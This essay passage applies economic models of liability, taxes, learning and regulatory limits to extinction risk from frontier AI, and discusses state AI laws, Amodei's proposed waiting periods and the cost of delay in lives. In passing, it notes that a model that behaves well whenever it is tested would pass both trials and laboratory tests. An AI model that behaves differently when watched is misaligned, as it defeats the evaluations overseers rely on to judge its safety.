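In another 1984 paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell considers using liability and regulation together. A regulator who can't tell which firms are most dangerous sets one standard for all. If the firms also face lawsuits, the standard can be looser, because the more dangerous firms will go beyond it if they have enough assets to lose. This doesn't justify loosening a standard meant to prevent extinction, because the threat of lawsuits wouldn't make firms any more careful.

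Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also says that AI needs both regulation and liability, "not either alone", and that complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

### Learning by waiting

A regulator may also be able to learn more before deciding. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) examines how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. A disaster would do damage in every sector using the new technology. Some of those sectors could switch back to the old technology, and the rest would have to bear the damage.

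Society starts with a probability μ that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate λ, so each year without it is good news:

rate of change of μ = −λμ(1 − μ)

In their main example, a sector should adopt the new technology when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The discount rate is ρ, the chance that the sector can't switch back is η, and δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is the extra output from adopting now. The right side is the yearly chance that a disaster happens and the sector can't switch back, multiplied by what it would then lose.

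Acemoglu and Lensman assume an initial 20% probability that a disaster is coming, after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, then under the formula the first sectors adopt the new one after about 18 years and the last after about 43. If it grows at 3.8%, the first sectors adopt it after nine years, but the last adopt it only after 59 years.

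Full adoption takes longer for the faster technology because the damage grows with its power. A short delay also gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But the waits depend partly on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early users would take a risk for almost no gain.

Firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this, but it has to differ between sectors. In the slower-growth example, the tax would start at about 71% of output in a sector where the damage would be four times output and firms would bear half of it. If the government can't set separate taxes, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting firms in the other sectors decide for themselves.

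### Learning by using

In that model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) calls this "lab learning" and considers the alternative, in which people discover harm only by using AI.

His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Suppose full use brings $1 trillion of benefits per period, harmful AI does $4 trillion of damage per period, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. If nobody could learn whether AI was harmful, society should use it only if the chance of harm was below 25%.

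Now suppose the chance is 35%, and society can stop using AI after the first period. Full use has an expected loss of $0.4 trillion in that period. But there is a 65% chance that AI proves harmless, and the benefits of continuing are then worth $0.9 trillion. Multiplying the two gives $0.585 trillion, so the experiment is worthwhile. In general, full use is best when

μ ≤ (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where μ is the chance that AI is harmful, b is the benefit per period, d is the damage, and δ is now the weight on the second period. With these numbers, the limit is 39%. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs imply a plus.)

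The answer changes if society can't undo its first step. The table shows how much of the economy should use AI in the first period.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning, can stop | Learning, can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All | All | All |
| 20% | All | All | 69% |
| 28% | None | All | 42% |
| 35% | None | All | None |
| 50% | None | None | None |

When society can't reverse its choice to use AI, the chance to learn more makes optimists more cautious, because they can keep AI out of part of the economy until they know more. It makes mild pessimists more willing to use AI, because a partial trial might reassure them. Gans's formula allows such a trial when the chance of harm is as high as 33%, but above about 29% the trial is worth less than never using AI.

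The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for products such as drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. For example, a test might show that AI makes homework harder to mark but miss the new ways students learn from AI over several years.

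### A limit that holds whatever the firm learns

In the models so far, the government knows as much as the firms. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a firm that learns privately about a technology while developing it. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn, how fast, or whether it will learn anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the best result when the firm learns in whatever way is worst for the regulator.

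Under the best rule, the firm pays a fixed entry fee, can develop up to a set limit at no further charge, and is banned from going beyond it. The regulator uses its initial estimate of the danger to set the limit where the combined expected benefit to the firm and the public is highest. The fee equals everything the firm would expect to gain by developing up to the limit without learning anything new.

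Below the limit, the firm can respond to bad news. For any estimate of the danger, it wants to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator does, so if it stops early, the regulator will want it to stop too. A charge on each step could make the firm stop when both would be better off if it continued.

The limit protects the public from a firm that is optimistic enough to continue when the public would want it to stop. The 10,000 insiders in the example firm broke even at a one-in-ten chance of extinction, while humanity broke even at one in 8 million. A firm whose honest estimate is between those figures will want to continue. Under a constant tax on each step, the absence of disaster can keep such a firm just confident enough to continue, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show that there may be no bound on how badly this turns out for the public.

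A regulator that learns about the danger can raise or lower the limit, but it should respond only to its own evidence and ignore the firm's continued willingness to invest. A steep enough tax would work much like a limit, since nobody would want to pay it.

### When the first bad signal is the catastrophe

Gans's argument for faster adoption fails if the first sign of danger is a catastrophe that kills everyone. Using AI at a 35% chance of harm was worthwhile only because society could stop using it. With the same benefits and a loss of $80 quadrillion, the highest acceptable risk falls from 39% to about one in 42,000. Gans doesn't claim that the argument holds in this case, because he is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks.

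Starting small doesn't help either if the only possible bad news is extinction. Anyone alive to make the next decision will have seen no disaster so far. A plan to expand after each safe year is therefore a fixed timetable for expansion, because nobody will ever use the option to stop.

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting applies only partly to extinction risk. In their model, too, the disaster is the first bad signal, but people live through it, and it reveals the danger even to those who never adopted the technology. In the slower-growth example, the probability of disaster falls from 20% to about 9% before the first sector adopts. If extinction risk can be detected only by using the technology, 18 years of waiting would leave the probability at 20%. Adopting the technology sector by sector also offers little protection if its use in one sector could kill everyone. Waiting is useful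 if researchers can find the danger without releasing it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's limit is weakened least by the lack of a warning. Under their rule, the worst case is that the firm learns nothing, so the limit doesn't depend on a warning. It does depend on the regulator's first estimate of the risk, and if that estimate is much too low, the limit will be much too high. Weitzman's comparison doesn't depend on a warning either, because nobody learns anything in his model.

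Test results and failures that people survive can restore much of the value of learning. Suppose the firm with the one-in-a-million project can first try its system on a small group of users. If the system would kill everyone, there is a 90% chance that the trial produces a visible failure and the firm withdraws the system. There is a 1% chance that the trial itself kills everyone, and a 9% chance that the trial reveals nothing and the full release kills everyone. The overall risk falls to one in 10 million, and the expected harm falls to $8 billion, which is less than the $10 billion gain. The project can therefore go ahead if the trial is cheap.

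If the trial exposed only 80% of deadly systems, the expected harm would be $16 billion and the firm should abandon the project. To reach the break-even risk of one in 8 million, the trial has to expose at least seven out of eight deadly systems. A laboratory test with the same success rate would be better than the trial, provided it carried no risk of its own. The success rate is hard to know, because a model that behaves well whenever people test it would pass both the trial and the laboratory test.

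### State laws and a proposal to slow down

American law on frontier AI is mostly about collecting information. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a first violation could cost them up to $1 million. Illinois has passed a similar law, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

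Incident reports are useful because they are partial signals, and publishing them stops a company from keeping its near misses secret. But none of these requirements makes a developer get permission before training or releasing a model. A $1 million fine is also far smaller than the $80 billion of expected harm from the one-in-a-million project.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public were unacceptable. A developer would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

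Amodei rejects a general pause because he thinks that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities.

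David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use the rules to keep out smaller rivals. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while firms that make many small custom models can't. This is a reasonable objection to applying the same rules to everyone. A revenue threshold like New York's avoids much of the problem, but it exempts smaller firms, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify. Anthropic may well gain from rules that burden its rivals, but whether the rules would reduce the risk is a separate question.

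Another criticism is that the plan would barely slow AI development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate the group thinks is slightly too low. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They could both be right, since a company that delays training can lose much of its lead while research continues there and everywhere else.

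The proposed waiting period would have a larger effect. Lifland expects that if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, developers would carry on with their previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from one group's model, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain.

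Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. Lifland thinks even that is too short and wants the United States to pause AI research while it negotiates an international slowdown with China. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself.

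### The lives a delay could cost

If AI would save lives, slowing it down means some people die who would otherwise have lived. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and that a delay postpones this benefit. A year's delay would then cost 6 million lives, and a single day would cost about 16,000. Removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction saves an average of 8,000 of the people alive today, so it wouldn't justify waiting even one day. (The example project is different because its whole benefit was $10 billion.)

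The case for delay therefore depends on a much larger risk. On the same assumptions, a year's delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points, or about one in 1,300. If the risk is 5%, the delay has to remove only 1.5% of it. If AI would prevent half of all deaths instead of a tenth, the delay has to remove 7.5% of that risk.

These figures include only people alive today and weight every death equally. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. So would counting years of life, since most people who die of disease are old, while extinction would kill everyone, including the young. Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that short delays do little harm leaves out the people who would die waiting for a cure, because their model has a single household that lives forever.

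On these assumptions, about 2 million people would die because of the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock calculate. To break even, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about one in 4,000. Whether it could do that depends on what safety researchers would achieve in those four months, which nobody has measured.
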